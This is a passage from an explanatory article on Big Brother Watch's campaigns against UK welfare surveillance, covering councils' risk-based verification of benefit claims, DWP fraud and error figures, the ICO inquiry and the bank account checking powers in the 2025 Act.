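# Silkie Carlo and Big Brother Watch on welfare surveillance: the Poverty Panopticon report and the DWP's bank account powers

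## Big Brother Watch, Silkie Carlo and fraud checks in British benefits

Big Brother Watch is a British civil liberties group that campaigns against state surveillance. Since 2021 it has published two investigations of the software that public bodies use to check benefit claims, and from 2023 it opposed government plans to make banks check claimants' accounts. Throughout this work, it has argued that people should not have to accept profiling, or monitoring without suspicion, in order to receive state support.

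*It's the poorest in society who are being surveilled* (Williams, 2021) quotes the worry of Jake Hurfurt, who heads Big Brother Watch's investigations, that "as a condition for state support" people now "have to undergo this kind of monitoring and profiling". Silkie Carlo, the group's director, has made a narrower argument about bank accounts. In Big Issue's news report *DWP could violate human rights with plan to snoop on benefit claimants*, published when the first version of the bank power was before Parliament, she agreed that the state should deal with fraud and noted that it could already review suspects' bank statements. She objected to "intrusive generalised financial surveillance across the population", whether or not anyone had committed a crime. In a briefing on the later bill, published by UK Parliament, the group also objected to unequal treatment, warning of a "second-tier justice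 system for people on the poverty line".

Carlo became director in January 2018, a month after Big Brother Watch (2017) announced her appointment. She came from Liberty, an older human rights organisation, where she ran a programme on technology and human rights. She is probably better known for her campaign against live facial recognition than for any work on welfare. According to Big Brother Watch's *Our team* page, colleagues do much of the welfare work, with Hurfurt running investigations and Jasleen Chaggar, a legal and policy officer, covering financial privacy.

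The group relies on freedom of information requests, which use a legal right to ask public bodies for records they hold. Its 2021 report on councils drew on hundreds of these requests. Some requests lead to court cases. According to Big Brother Watch's *Welfare Data Watch*, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the ministry that runs most benefits, went to court to withhold details of the data risks of one of its models. The group also takes its findings to Parliament. Carlo and Susannah Copson, then its legal and policy officer, are the contacts on a briefing that Big Brother Watch (2024) wrote for the House of Lords. On the bank powers, the group also gave evidence to the bill committee, commissioned an opinion from two barristers and, according to Big Brother Watch's *Stop Bank Spying*, collected 242,290 signatures on a petition.

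Big Brother Watch uses a campaigner's methods and vocabulary, such as "bank spying". The documents it obtains are often the best available evidence of how the checks work, but its descriptions of what the checks could reveal are more disputed. A DWP spokesperson told Big Issue that the group's claim that the bank power would expose people's movements, opinions and medical information was "entirely false".

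### The benefits and their rules

Councils run Housing Benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent, and Council Tax Support, which reduces their council tax, the local tax on homes. The DWP runs Universal Credit, for people of working age who are out of work or on low pay; Pension Credit, which tops up the income of poorer people above State Pension age; and Employment and Support Allowance (ESA), for people whose illness or disability limits the work they can do.

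Universal Credit is gradually replacing Housing Benefit for people of working age, who can now make a new Housing Benefit claim only if they live in supported, sheltered or temporary housing. Pensioners still apply to the council. As claimants moved, spending on Housing Benefit fell from £15.4bn to £12.9bn in the year to March 2026, while spending on Universal Credit rose from £65.3bn to £79.2bn. Critics who want to know how the state checks claimants therefore now have to ask mainly the DWP rather than councils.

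Most of these benefits are means-tested, so what a person receives depends on income and savings. Universal Credit has a capital limit of £16,000, and a claimant with savings above that gets nothing. Savings between £6,000 and £16,000 reduce the payment in steps. Pension Credit has no upper limit on savings, but each £500 above £10,000 counts as another £1 of weekly income. The current "New Style" ESA depends on past National Insurance contributions, and savings do not affect it.

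Time abroad can also end entitlement. Flanagan's *Can the DWP really check your bank account?* gives the usual limit for Pension Credit as four weeks, though the rules allow longer for some reasons, such as medical treatment. So a pensioner who spends five weeks with family overseas may owe money back even if they hid nothing and didn't know the rule existed.

### Fraud, error and the case for more checking

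The DWP estimates its losses by having a specialist team recheck a sample of claims. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) divides the overpayments the team finds into three kinds. An overpayment is classed as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information or failed to report a change, if they could reasonably be expected to understand that it mattered, and if there is evidence or suspicion of intent. Claimant error is the same failure without evidence or suspicion of intent. Official error is a mistake or delay by the DWP, a council or the tax authority, HMRC, to which nobody outside those bodies contributed.

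The definition of fraud includes "suspicion", so a claim can count as fraud without anyone being charged or convicted. Reviewers make this judgement on a sample of claims.

| Benefit | Spending | Overpaid | Fraud | Claimant error | Official error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | £79.2bn | £6,720m (8.5%) | £5,420m | £690m | £610m |
| Pension Credit | £6.1bn | £620m (10.0%) | £210m | £280m | £120m |
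| ESA | £7.0bn | £240m (3.4%) | £100m | £110m | £20m |
| Housing Benefit | £12.9bn | £800m (6.2%) | £460m | £270m | £60m |
| All DWP spending on benefits | £308.6bn | £9,900m (3.2%) | £6,800m | £2,000m | £1,100m |

The table gives the DWP's estimates for the year to March 2026, except the ESA rate, which comes from reviews in 2021 and 2022. The total is estimated from samples and probably lies between £9.1bn and £10.7bn. Many articles still quote £9.5bn, the figure first published for the year before. After recoveries, the net loss is £8.6bn. The DWP's own mistakes also caused £1.2bn of underpayments, slightly more than the overpayments they caused.

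So nearly a third of the overpaid money was not fraud, even by the DWP's broad definition. The proportion varies widely between benefits. Fraud dominates in Universal Credit, where the main causes are undeclared earnings, partners and savings. In Pension Credit, honest mistakes cost more than fraud. A third of Pension Credit claims were overpaid, but more than half of those by under £10 a week, and savings and time abroad account for over half of the money. Calling the bank checks an anti-fraud measure is therefore reasonably accurate for Universal Credit but inaccurate for Pension Credit.

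The government's case for more checking starts with the information the DWP lacks. According to the DWP's factsheet on the bank power, it can verify earnings against HMRC's data but relies on people to report savings, investments and time abroad "accurately and honestly". When they do not, the taxpayer loses money and the claimant builds up a debt. The UK government's *Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill Overview* gives the wider aim as protecting public money by reducing "public sector fraud, error and debt". The argument about debt is better than critics tend to allow, because a person who drifts over the capital limit and hears about it after two months is in much less trouble than one who hears after three years.

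The DWP also faces outside pressure. In its *DWP Report on Accounts 2025 26* (2026), the National Audit Office, the public auditor, qualified its opinion on the department's accounts because of fraud and error, meaning that it approved them only with reservations. Westminster Brief's *Social Security* (2026) reports that Andrew Western, a DWP minister, has set a target of cutting the overpayment rate to 2.8% by 2028-29.

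How urgent the problem looks depends on the starting year. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), Western pointed out that the Universal Credit rate had fallen by 42% from its peak of 14.7% in 2021-22. The DWP's statisticians are more cautious about the latest fall, from 9.5% to 8.5%, which was not statistically significant. The longer fall is much more convincing, but the bank checks did not contribute to it, because the reviewers drew their latest Universal Credit sample between November 2024 and October 2025, before the bank power became law. Ministers can answer that the other tools have now found what they can and that the remaining problem is hidden savings. That may be right, but undeclared earnings and undeclared partners also remain, and a rule about savings will not detect them.

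Dunton (2026) reported in *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* that the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises government spending, wanted more ambitious plans from the DWP and thought the department paid too little attention to mistakes by its own staff.

### What the DWP could ask of banks before 2025

The DWP could already obtain bank records before the 2025 Act created its present bank power. Section 109B of the *Social Security Administration Act 1992* lets authorised officers demand information relevant to a benefit inquiry, and a 2001 amendment extended this to banks, credit reference agencies and utility companies. Under the amendment, according to the *Social Security Fraud Act 2001 Explanatory Notes*, an officer could ask only about particular people, identified by name or description, and needed reasonable grounds for the request.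 Disability Rights UK's *DWP Plans for Bank Account Surveillance Likely to Breach Privacy Law* summarises the rule as allowing the DWP to request details of a person's transactions only with reasonable grounds to suspect that person of fraud. From April 2002, DWP and council officers also had to follow the DWP's *Code of Practice on Obtaining Information* (2002).

Big Brother Watch points out that the DWP did not need to suspect fraud to ask claimants, rather than their banks, for statements. It could ask for them to assess or review a claim, for example. One woman who had received housing support told the group that an assessor had gone through her bank statements with her line by line, which "made me feel like a criminal".

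A means test checks everyone who applies, suspected or not, and no one can run one without asking people what they have. This is awkward for the broadest form of Big Brother Watch's central claim, that monitoring people without suspicion is wrong. If that were true, asking for a bank statement would also be wrong, and Big Brother Watch does not argue that. Its case has to rest on specific features of the newer checks: that a third party carries them out, that they cover people in bulk, that the claimant may not know about them, or that the criteria are secret. Each of these is a real difference from handing over a statement in person, but they are separate objections, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

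### A prison, a webpage and an algorithm

The group named its 2021 report *Poverty Panopticon* after a prison that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in the late eighteenth century, with cells in a ring around a central watchtower. Prisoners could never tell whether the guard was watching them, so they would behave as if he always was. The comparison is loose in one respect, because Bentham's prisoners knew about the tower, while Hurfurt told Williams he had struggled to find claimants who knew that a council had profiled them.

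Philip Alston visited Britain in November 2018 as the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty. He warned that the postwar welfare state was disappearing "behind a webpage and an algorithm" and that a "digital welfare state" was taking its place. *The Datafied Welfare State* (Dencik, 2021) also quotes his broader warning in 2019 that governments were using such systems to "automate, predict, identify, surveil, detect, target and punish".

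### Prediction and search

Alston's list groups things that work quite differently. For benefit checks, the important difference is between predicting whose claim may be wrong and searching for a specified fact.

Software compares past claims that turned out to be wrong with claims that were right, finds traits that are more common among the wrong ones, and gives each new claim a risk score, a number or band that estimates how likely it is to be fraudulent or mistaken. Dencik and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab call the general practice "citizen scoring". In one of their examples, from outside benefits, Bristol's council scored children for their risk of exploitation by how closely their families resembled those of known victims. A high score of this kind records only a resemblance to earlier cases and contains no fact about the case itself.

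Under the 2025 Act, the DWP gives banks a list of "eligibility indicators". Big Brother Watch's *What do the Government’s bank spying powers mean for me?* cites the two published examples, which are savings above £16,000 for someone on Universal Credit and more than four weeks apparently spent abroad for someone on Pension Credit. The group argues that a bank has to process the data of all its customers to find the accounts that meet these indicators.

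These checks have only just begun. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), a DWP answer to an MP dated 2 November, confirmed that the department had issued the first notice to a bank as part of a test. A week later, Lynch's *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (2026) reported that the Chancellor had dropped a plan to let officials see the savings of people applying for Universal Credit. However, IBTimes UK's *Can the DWP See Your Bank Statements?* (2026) still described the bank checks as under test on 11 November.

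Predictions and searches also go wrong in different ways. When a prediction flags a correct claim, known as a false positive, it is usually because the claimant resembles other people whose claims were wrong. If one of the traits used is a proxy, a data item such as a postcode that partly stands in for ethnicity or another protected characteristic, the mistakes will be concentrated in one group. A search goes wrong when the fact it finds is true but has an innocent explanation. Disability Rights UK gives the example of disabled people who keep their social care money in a separate account, where the balance can look like undeclared savings. Testing a model for bias would not help them, because the mistake can only be corrected by asking what the money is for.

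Neither bank account searches nor risk scores require suspicion of a particular person, so Big Brother Watch can object to both in the same terms. The DWP can defend a search by saying that the £16,000 limit applies by law to every Universal Credit claimant and that a bank balance is direct evidence of whether someone is over it. Councils have no comparable defence of risk scores, but they can say that they work out a score from the claim form, without looking inside anyone's bank account.

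## How councils scored benefit claimants: the 2021 Poverty Panopticon report

Big Brother Watch spent nine months researching *Poverty Panopticon* and published it on 20 July 2021. In its press release, Big Brother Watch (2021) reported over 2,000 freedom of information requests covering more than 400 local authorities. According to the report's introduction, reposted in johnmills.wales' *Algorithms & Benefits*, the researchers also searched contract listings and spending data for councils that had bought scoring software but claimed not to use algorithms.

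Some of those denials may have been honest. The *FoI Responses working paper* (2021), a University of Southampton survey on services for families, had the same problem. One council defined "data analytics" as "automated data processing with algorithms" and answered no to every question. Others answered no even though they used a tool that tracks low-income families. Counts based on such answers are probably too low.

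Jake Hurfurt led the research and spoke to the press about it. Silkie Carlo had commented on council algorithms earlier, in The Guardian's October 2019 article *One in three councils using algorithms to make welfare decisions*. She objected that vulnerable people were at the whim of "automated decisions" that "they have no idea about and can't challenge". Councils mainly dispute the word "decisions".

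### From claim form to risk band

Risk-Based Verification (RBV) began as a way for councils to do fewer checks on benefit claims. Councils used to ask every applicant for Housing Benefit for original documents. In 2011 the DWP told them they could match the checks to the risk of each claim, and from April 2012 any council could adopt RBV, according to medConfidential's *Annex 2* (2020), a critical study by a group that campaigns on medical privacy.

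The council's system records the applicant's household, income and savings, and the scoring software returns a risk band of low, medium or high in real time, as Cherwell District Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2025) describes. Most of the software came from TransUnion, a credit reference agency, or Xantura, a data firm that advertised a model with around 50 variables. Big Brother Watch's *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon* lists some of them: age, gender, number of children, whether the applicant has a partner, council tax band, sick pay, earlier claims and a profile of the postcode. The software adds up these factors using weights that the supplier sets and keeps secret.

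The DWP expected about 55% of claims to be rated low risk, 25% medium and 20% high. Big Brother Watch calls these shares targets, while Cherwell's officers write that the DWP "suggests" them. If a council tunes its software to match them, roughly the top-ranked fifth of claims will be rated "high risk" whether fraud in the area is common or rare.

Xantura gave some councils short profiles of the people in each band, and Big Brother Watch obtained them. The table shows these profiles alongside the proof that councils typically demand, though this varies by council.

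| Band | Expected share | Who tended to be in it | Typical proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | Single men under 25, out of work, with little capital, mostly on Jobseeker's Allowance, Income Support or ESA | Copies of documents, or nothing at all for earnings and savings |
| Medium | 25% | Couples aged 45 to 64 with children up to 10, often in council tax band C; more than usual have over £6,000 saved | Photocopies or scans |
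| High | 20% | Couples aged 35 to 54, many not working or working part-time, often with a previous claim | Originals, and perhaps credit checks, a recorded phone interview or a home visit |

Suppose a couple in their late forties apply for Council Tax Support. They have a nine-year-old, £7,000 in savings and a house in band C, so they fit the medium profile closely, and the council will probably accept scans of their payslips and bank statements. Now suppose one of them has gone part-time and they claimed once before, several years ago. Both facts are typical of the high band and may be enough to move them into it, though nobody outside Xantura could calculate whether they would. If the couple are moved, the council will require original documents and may send someone to the house.

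A benefits officer who thinks the band is too high cannot lower it. Under an Aylesbury Vale policy that medConfidential cites, the officer can only raise it, with a senior colleague's approval, for reasons such as earlier fraud or late reporting of a change. Nobody tells the couple their band, and they cannot appeal it.

Among applicants, young men with no job and no savings fell in the low band and got the lightest checks, probably because the DWP had often already checked their means for another benefit. People with some work, some savings or a complicated history got heavier checks. This pattern does not fit easily with Hurfurt's remark to Williams that the poorest are the ones under surveillance.

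### How a postcode can stand in for ethnicity

The postcode profiles came from the Office for National Statistics, which sorts small areas into types based on census results. One type, "Ethnicity Central", has a high proportion of non-white residents and many young adults who rent flats. Another, "Hard-Pressed Living", has an above-average white population, more social housing and fewer people with higher qualifications.

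An address in an "Ethnicity Central" area would add to the same couple's score if wrong claims were more common in such areas in the data Xantura used to build the model. This can happen even if the claim form doesn't ask about ethnicity. Because more of the people in these areas belong to ethnic minorities, people from ethnic minorities get more of the extra checks, even when their claims are correct. The past data may also be skewed, because an area that officers checked more closely will show more errors than an equally honest area that they didn't.

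The list of inputs does not give their weights, so it does not show whether they worked as a proxy in this way. "Hard-Pressed Living" might have added more to a score than "Ethnicity Central", and the extra checks would then have fallen more heavily on poor white areas.

### Rent, debt and children

The report also covered tools unrelated to benefit fraud. RentSense, made by Mobysoft, analyses payments on council tenants' rent accounts and gives housing officers a weekly list of people to contact. Camden Council described its pilot of the tool in an official record in January 2025. Each name on the list came with a reason, such as "Arrangement Broken" or "Housing Benefit Has Reduced". Camden was owed nearly £18 million in rent and had no good way to decide whom to call first.

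Xantura's OneView combines records from across a council, including free-text case notes, to estimate a household's risk of debt or homelessness. Two London councils used a Covid version that Xantura said could predict who was likely to break self-isolation rules. Policy in Practice's Low Income Family Tracker (LIFT) uses councils' benefit data to find households in financial trouble. Hillingdon's Project AXIS gathers information from police, schools, care homes and social media to assess which children may turn to crime, on the principle that "no piece of information is too small".

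These tools differ in what a council does with the result. Calling a tenant about arrears or offering support to a family in debt may help them. A record that marks a child as a possible future criminal is much harder to present as help. Big Brother Watch compared AXIS to the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, a database the data protection regulator had found unlawful.

### What the headline numbers count

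The press release led with three figures, and its footnotes explain how the group reached them.

Big Brother Watch announced that councils' algorithms had secretly scored 540,000 benefit applicants. The group got this number by counting everyone who received Housing Benefit in areas that used RBV, so it is an estimate of how many people lived under the practice, not a count of scores. Cherwell scores only new claims, so at a council like that, someone whose claim was older than the software might never have been scored. At least one council also applies RBV to existing awards, according to Open Council Network's *Risk Based Valuation Policy* (2023). The true number could be larger, as the group thought, because the count leaves out people who receive only Council Tax Support.

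The figure of 1.6 million people in social housing comes from Mobysoft's marketing for RentSense. The report's introduction gives it as 1.6 million tenancies, and a tenancy can cover a whole family. As the vendor, Mobysoft also has an incentive to give a high figure.

The third figure is the number of people whose data went into tools that predict abuse, homelessness or unemployment, which the group put at over 250,000. It added everyone it knew Bristol's council had profiled to the Housing Benefit claimants in six areas that used LIFT. It had no numbers for OneView or Project AXIS, the two systems that the press release described in most detail, so the total excludes them and is probably too low.

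The report's introduction also gave the share of authorities that score benefit applicants as about one in three, whereas the press release gave the number as "over 50 councils". Out of 400 authorities, these figures cannot both be right for the same date. BBC News' *Council algorithms mass profile millions, campaigners say* reported that just over 300 bodies replied, of which 86 had used the software at some point in the previous three years and 55 still did. The 86 are about 29% of those that replied, close to a third, while the 55 are 18%. Big Brother Watch has since changed its wording to "at one time, 1 in 3".

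The number had fallen from around 80 in four years, mostly because Universal Credit left councils with fewer new claims to score. Gedling Borough Council (2021) cancelled its policy a month before the report came out, after TransUnion confirmed in writing that the service was no longer profitable and would end that October. Hurfurt thought the number had also fallen because the DWP had begun to score existing Housing Benefit claims itself.

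### Four charges against the councils

Big Brother Watch called the algorithms "secretive, unevidenced, incredibly invasive and likely discriminatory". The evidence for these four charges is uneven.

Big Brother Watch's strongest criticism is of the secrecy. The DWP told councils in its 2011 circular not to publish their risk categories, and Reading Borough Council's *Housing Benefit & Council Tax Support Scheme* shows that Reading still withholds its whole policy. Two facts weaken the councils' reasonable defence that applicants who know what raises a score can leave it off the form. Some councils publish the proof they require for each band, and medConfidential pointed out that claimants can work out their own band from what the council asks for.

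That defence does not justify secrecy towards the councils themselves. North Tyneside dropped TransUnion's system in 2019 after finding that most of the claims it had marked as high risk were not. Its officers wrote that "TransUnion provides no reason for a case meeting a high-risk category" and that in most cases they could not find one. TransUnion told The Guardian that the classification was "ultimately a matter for the local authorities to decide" and that each council could monitor accuracy and adapt its criteria, but it is hard to see how a council can adapt criteria it cannot inspect.

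Councils should be able to show whether RBV works, but mostly they have not. Williams cites a claim that Xantura's technology could save a council £127,000 a year, but one council told Big Brother Watch that its system had "yet to realise most of its predicted financial efficiencies", and medConfidential found that RBV was failing councils' own value-for-money tests. The software was cheap. Gedling saved £15,805 a year by giving it up, and Broxtowe Borough Council (2021) saved £9,360. RBV would not have to free much staff time to cover that cost, so the shortage of figures is odd. When Reading's audit committee reviewed the policy for 2025/26, members asked whether high-risk claims contained proportionally more fraud than low-risk ones, and what the council saved after paying for the software. Reading had been using RBV for about fifteen years, but the manager had to go away and find out.

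Even a good answer to the committee's first question would need careful interpretation, because officers examine high-risk claims more closely and so will find more problems with them even if the bands are meaningless. A fair test would give the same full check to a random sample of claims from every band. medConfidential says some councils run blind samples, but "unevidenced" is still a fair description of what the public has seen.

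The phrase "incredibly invasive" fits some of the tools much better than others. The group's examples of intrusive data, such as people's sex lives, anger management and dangerous dogs, all concern OneView. Williams traces the first two to a proposal document from Shropshire's council about what case notes could contain, which does not prove that a model used them. RBV mainly uses information from the claim form, most of which a council needs anyway to calculate the benefit. TransUnion's "national claimant register", which it uses to compare applications across councils, is a more serious intrusion because one claim can leave a person on a private company's database for years.

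With RBV the intrusion comes afterwards, in the checks. Cherwell's officers argue that without it every applicant would face the maximum demand for documents and payments would be slower. This is the councils' best argument, and for the 55% in the low band it is plainly correct. However, the DWP required RBV to be "cost neutral", so councils had to use the time they saved to check the riskier claims. medConfidential cites a West Norfolk council paper in which the 20% of claims in the high band get 75% of the checking and the 25% in the medium band get the rest. A high-risk claim gets nearly four times the checking it would get if the same effort were spread evenly, and a medium-risk claim gets about the same. Councils had time for home visits and recorded interviews because most people no longer had to prove much. This is a good arrangement if the bands are accurate, but in North Tyneside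 they were not, and people waited for money for no reason that the council could find.

The report's last charge was only that the algorithms were "likely" discriminatory, which was appropriately cautious. Age is certainly an input, and two days before the report appeared, the Guardian covered calls for a legal review on that ground in *Calls for legal review of UK welfare screening system which factors in age* (2021). Cherwell says that the Equality Act 2010 allows service providers to use age to prevent fraud, and that its software uses no other protected characteristic. Xantura's list includes gender, so that assurance does not hold for every council.

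Councils' own assessments of the risk are poor. Ealing judged the effect on protected groups to be neutral because RBV applied to everybody, but a rule that applies to everybody can still disadvantage one group more than others, which the law calls indirect discrimination. In 2013 Harrow said that no group would suffer disproportionately, even though it also said it could not tell in advance which groups would fall into which band. It later dropped RBV on the basis of a new equality assessment, having found that people in supported and temporary accommodation normally fell into the medium or high band and so gained nothing from the lighter checks. Neither the councils nor Big Brother Watch produced a breakdown of bands by ethnicity, so the charge of racial bias remains a well-founded suspicion.

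### The complaint to the Information Commissioner

Big Brother Watch took its findings to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and asked for an "urgent inquiry". The ICO held an inquiry and questioned software suppliers, the DWP and 11 councils chosen for their location and the size of their benefits workload. Bonner (2023), in *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities*, announced the result eighteen months after Big Brother Watch's report. The ICO had found no evidence of discrimination or unlawful use, and none that claimants suffered "any harms or financial detriment". It understood there was "meaningful human involvement" before any final decision on entitlement. Many suppliers had told it they used a "simple algorithm", not AI.

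The complaint had clearly failed, and the DWP quoted the outcome in its next annual report. The outcome also matched the position of the Local Government Association, which represents English councils and had said all along that they use data "to inform decisions and not to make decisions".

The finding is weaker than it sounds. A human decides whether the couple in the example get their Council Tax Support, but the software sets how much they must prove first, and the human is not allowed to reduce it. European data protection law, which Britain kept after Brexit, restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. medConfidential argued that RBV fell under that rule. The argument depends on whether a demand for more documents, and the delay that may follow, is significant enough. For a household behind on its rent, it might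 well be. Using a simple algorithm doesn't resolve the concern about proxies either, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity in a basic sum as easily as in a neural network.

The ICO's method also limited what it could find. The released parts of its *Inquiry Closure Record* describe questions to suppliers and councils and a review of their replies, but no comparison of scores between groups. Councils that had never made such a comparison had no results to report. The ICO let each council judge whether the processing was necessary. North Tyneside's delayed payments, reported by the Guardian in 2019, look like financial detriment, although that council had stopped using the system well before the inquiry. When someone later asked for the findings on the DWP, the ICO (2023) released only part of them and withheld its letter to the department.

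Bonner did advise councils to review the data they process, to tell people about new uses of it, and to consider a formal assessment of the privacy risks. Big Brother Watch had wanted a rule requiring assessments of this kind before councils use any predictive tool, so the advice met only part of its request.

### A partial register, and RBV today

The group's other main demand was a public register of the algorithms that inform public decisions. Hurfurt argued that councils would face questions about their systems if they had to describe them in public. The government now publishes such records on its website, including Camden's entry for RentSense. Councils take part by choice, but central departments have a duty to do so. *Suspicion by Design*, Big Brother Watch's later report on the DWP, accuses the department of refusing to meet that duty.

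Camden could not find out how RentSense weighs its data because Mobysoft treats that as intellectual property, and the council's entry gives the model version as "Unknown (supplier did not share)". The accuracy of "typically 95%+" is Mobysoft's own figure. Camden planned to compare the tenants on the list with its own equalities data to see whether the tool singled out any group. A council can do this check without the supplier's help, but the RBV councils had mostly skipped it.

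RBV is still in use on a smaller scale. Cherwell District Council's *Risk Based Verification Policy* (2026) records that councillors approved it for another year in March 2026, and Reading kept it for 2025/26. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2021 count, so the number of councils that still use RBV is unknown. Most working-age people can no longer newly claim Housing Benefit, so the software now mainly scores pensioners and people of any age who ask for help with their council tax.

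## What the bank account powers are and how they became law

### The clause of November 2023

The Conservative government introduced the first version of the bank power in November 2023 as an amendment to the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill), which was mainly about data protection law. A committee of MPs had finished going through the bill line by line months earlier, so it never examined the new clause. The Commons passed the clause after a short debate.

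The clause would have let the DWP order a bank to search for accounts that received a benefit and matched criteria the department had chosen. It covered every benefit the DWP pays, including the State Pension, and extended to linked accounts, meaning the same person's other accounts at that bank. Savings do not affect the State Pension, so a bank could have found little of use for checking it except signs that someone had moved abroad or died. The power would still have covered millions of pensioners who claim no other benefit.

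The clause did not provide for an independent reviewer or expressly forbid the DWP from asking for details of transactions. This helps explain why Big Brother Watch and the DWP disagreed flatly about whether the checks would expose people's movements and opinions, since the group was worried about what the clause allowed and the department was describing what it intended to ask for.

### The campaign and the election

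Big Brother Watch ran a petition against the clause, wrote briefings for Parliament and held an event in the House of Lords in March 2024. More than 40 organisations joined it in opposing the power. Silkie Carlo's main public objection was that the power reached people nobody suspected of fraud.

The DPDI Bill was still in the Lords when the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called a general election in May 2024. Unfinished bills lapse when Parliament closes for an election, unless the parties agree to hurry them through in the last few days. They did not do so for this one, and the bank power lapsed with it.

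Big Brother Watch says it defeated the plan, but the election is a simpler explanation, because the whole bill fell, including parts on subjects such as digital identity that Labour later revived. The campaign may still have contributed, since peers from several parties had criticised the bank clause, and a disputed bill is harder to hurry through when the opposition has to agree. But Labour announced its own bank power within three months of taking office, so the campaign had not persuaded the new government to drop the idea. The campaign more plausibly influenced the limits Labour added, since several of them addressed critics' complaints about the first version.

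### What Labour kept and changed

Labour divided the contents of the old bill between two laws. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept much of the data law but left out the bank power. The government put that power in the Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Bill, which it introduced in January 2025. The bill became law late that year as the 2025 Act. The government calls the new version of the power the Eligibility Verification Measure (EVM).

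Carlo opposed Labour's plan on much the same grounds as the Conservative one. When the government announced it in September 2024, she also warned of an injustice like the Post Office's Horizon scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to hundreds of wrongful convictions. A bank's record of a balance will usually be right, unlike Horizon's figures, but officials could still treat a computer's output as proof of dishonesty, as happened with Horizon. Whether they do depends on how the DWP follows up a match.

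The 2025 Act kept the main design of the first version. Banks still search without suspicion of any particular person, the DWP still chooses the criteria, and the searches still include linked accounts. The biggest change is to the list of benefits. In an answer that UK Parliament published on 9 November 2026, the DWP confirmed that the EVM covers only Universal Credit, Pension Credit and ESA. It also confirmed that the Act excludes the State Pension and that adding any other benefit would need Parliament's approval.

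Bank searches can also affect benefits that are not on the list, such as Housing Benefit. Under DWP's *Code of Practice on Eligibility Verification Notices* (2026), officials who find a mistake in one benefit may use the same information to reassess another. If they find that a pensioner's Pension Credit is wrong, for example, they may tell the council that pays that person's Housing Benefit, and the council can then act on that information.

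The Act also forbids banks to send the DWP transaction information or "special category" data, such as a person's ethnicity, religion or politics. The only exception is that a bank may confirm that someone receives the benefit in question. A bank that breaks this rule can face a penalty. The ban answers the group's fears about the first version more fully than a minister's assurance could, because a later government would have to change the law to get the data.

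The DWP could not use the power until its code of practice was in force, and it published the code on 14 May 2026. Failing to follow the code is not in itself unlawful, but a court can take the failure into account. The DWP must consult the public before making any substantial change to the code.

An independent reviewer must report on the EVM every year, and the report must go before Parliament. The reviewer has to consider whether the DWP and the banks have followed the rules and how well the power has helped to find incorrect payments. The reviewer does not have to consider how many people the checks flagged wrongly or what happened to them, but may do so, and can meet claimants and charities to find out. The DWP must give the reviewer relevant information on request, though it will not give unrestricted access to its systems.

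The Act also lets the DWP collect debts straight from people's bank accounts, through direct deduction orders, and ask a court to ban persistent non-payers from driving. *DWP to ban people from driving to recover benefit debts* (McRae, 2026) reported experts' fears for vulnerable people when the government set out these plans in June. Both powers apply once the DWP has decided that someone owes money, so they are separate from the EVM, although a bank match could be the first step towards such a debt.

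### From the notice to the match

The DWP starts a check by sending a bank an Eligibility Verification Notice (EVN). It must first offer to discuss the practical requirements with the bank. Authorised DWP staff then record why the request is necessary and proportionate, meaning that its aim justifies the intrusion and that the DWP is asking for no more than it needs. They must also assess its effect on the right to private life. A senior civil servant in the department approves each notice. No judge or outside body has to agree beforehand, although the bank can seek a review or appeal to a tribunal.

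The notice specifies a benefit and one or more eligibility indicators but names no claimants. The law forbids the DWP to give banks personal data under this power, so officials cannot use a notice to ask about a particular person. Under the older power, an officer had to identify someone first. Leaving out names stops the DWP from giving banks a list of people on benefits, but it also means the bank has to work out which of its customers receive the benefit.

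Once the bank has found those accounts, it adds any others the same person holds with it. Current, savings and investment accounts count, as do some children's accounts that an adult holds on trust, but credit cards, business accounts and accounts outside the United Kingdom do not.

Each bank looks only at its own records, so someone who receives Universal Credit at one bank and keeps £20,000 at another will not match. The second bank sees no benefit payment, and the DWP cannot tell it whom to look for. Anyone who wants to hide savings can easily use this gap, but people who forgot to report their savings, or never knew the rule, have no reason to keep them at a different bank. The EVM may therefore be better at finding mistakes than determined fraud. If so, the government's argument about stopping debts from building up would fit the EVM better than the argument about catching cheats.

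The bank next compares the accounts with the indicators. For Universal Credit, the DWP may set the savings threshold at the £16,000 capital limit, above it, or below it to check claims where savings should reduce the payment rather than end it. With a lower threshold, the DWP would receive many more records of people who have done nothing wrong, because plenty of people with £8,000 in savings have declared it and receive the right amount.

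For time abroad, the bank may report dates when the account was used continuously outside the country. This is weaker evidence than a balance, because if a husband and wife share an account and only the husband travels, his spending could make it look as though both have left.

For each match, the bank sends the account holder's name and date of birth, the sort code and account number, and details of how the account met the indicator. The information must be no more than a year old, except that the bank can give the date when the account most recently began to meet the indicator, however long ago that was. This helps officials estimate how long an overpayment may have lasted. A notice can require a single search or regular searches for up to a year.

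Some of the people whose details reach the DWP will not be claimants, because the bank knows which account receives a benefit payment but not whose claim it is for. The table shows what the bank may send if the accounts meet the indicators.

| Account that receives the benefit | Accounts the bank may report | What the DWP does with the details |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant's own account | That account and the claimant's others at the bank, including joint ones | Compares them with the claim |
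| A joint account | All the accounts that either holder has at the bank | Uses what is relevant to the claim and destroys the rest |
| The personal account of an appointee, who manages a claim for someone else | The appointee's accounts | Destroys them, unless the appointee also claims a benefit that the notice covers |
| A private landlord's personal account | The landlord's accounts | Destroys them, with the same exception |
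| A business account | None | Receives nothing |

Banks can report the most when a benefit is paid into a joint account. If a woman has her Universal Credit paid into an account she shares with her elderly father, the bank may report his savings along with hers, even if he lives elsewhere and claims nothing. If the benefit went into her own account and she also shared one with him, the bank could report the shared account but none of his others. Few people are likely to know that the choice of account makes this difference.

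### What the DWP does with a match

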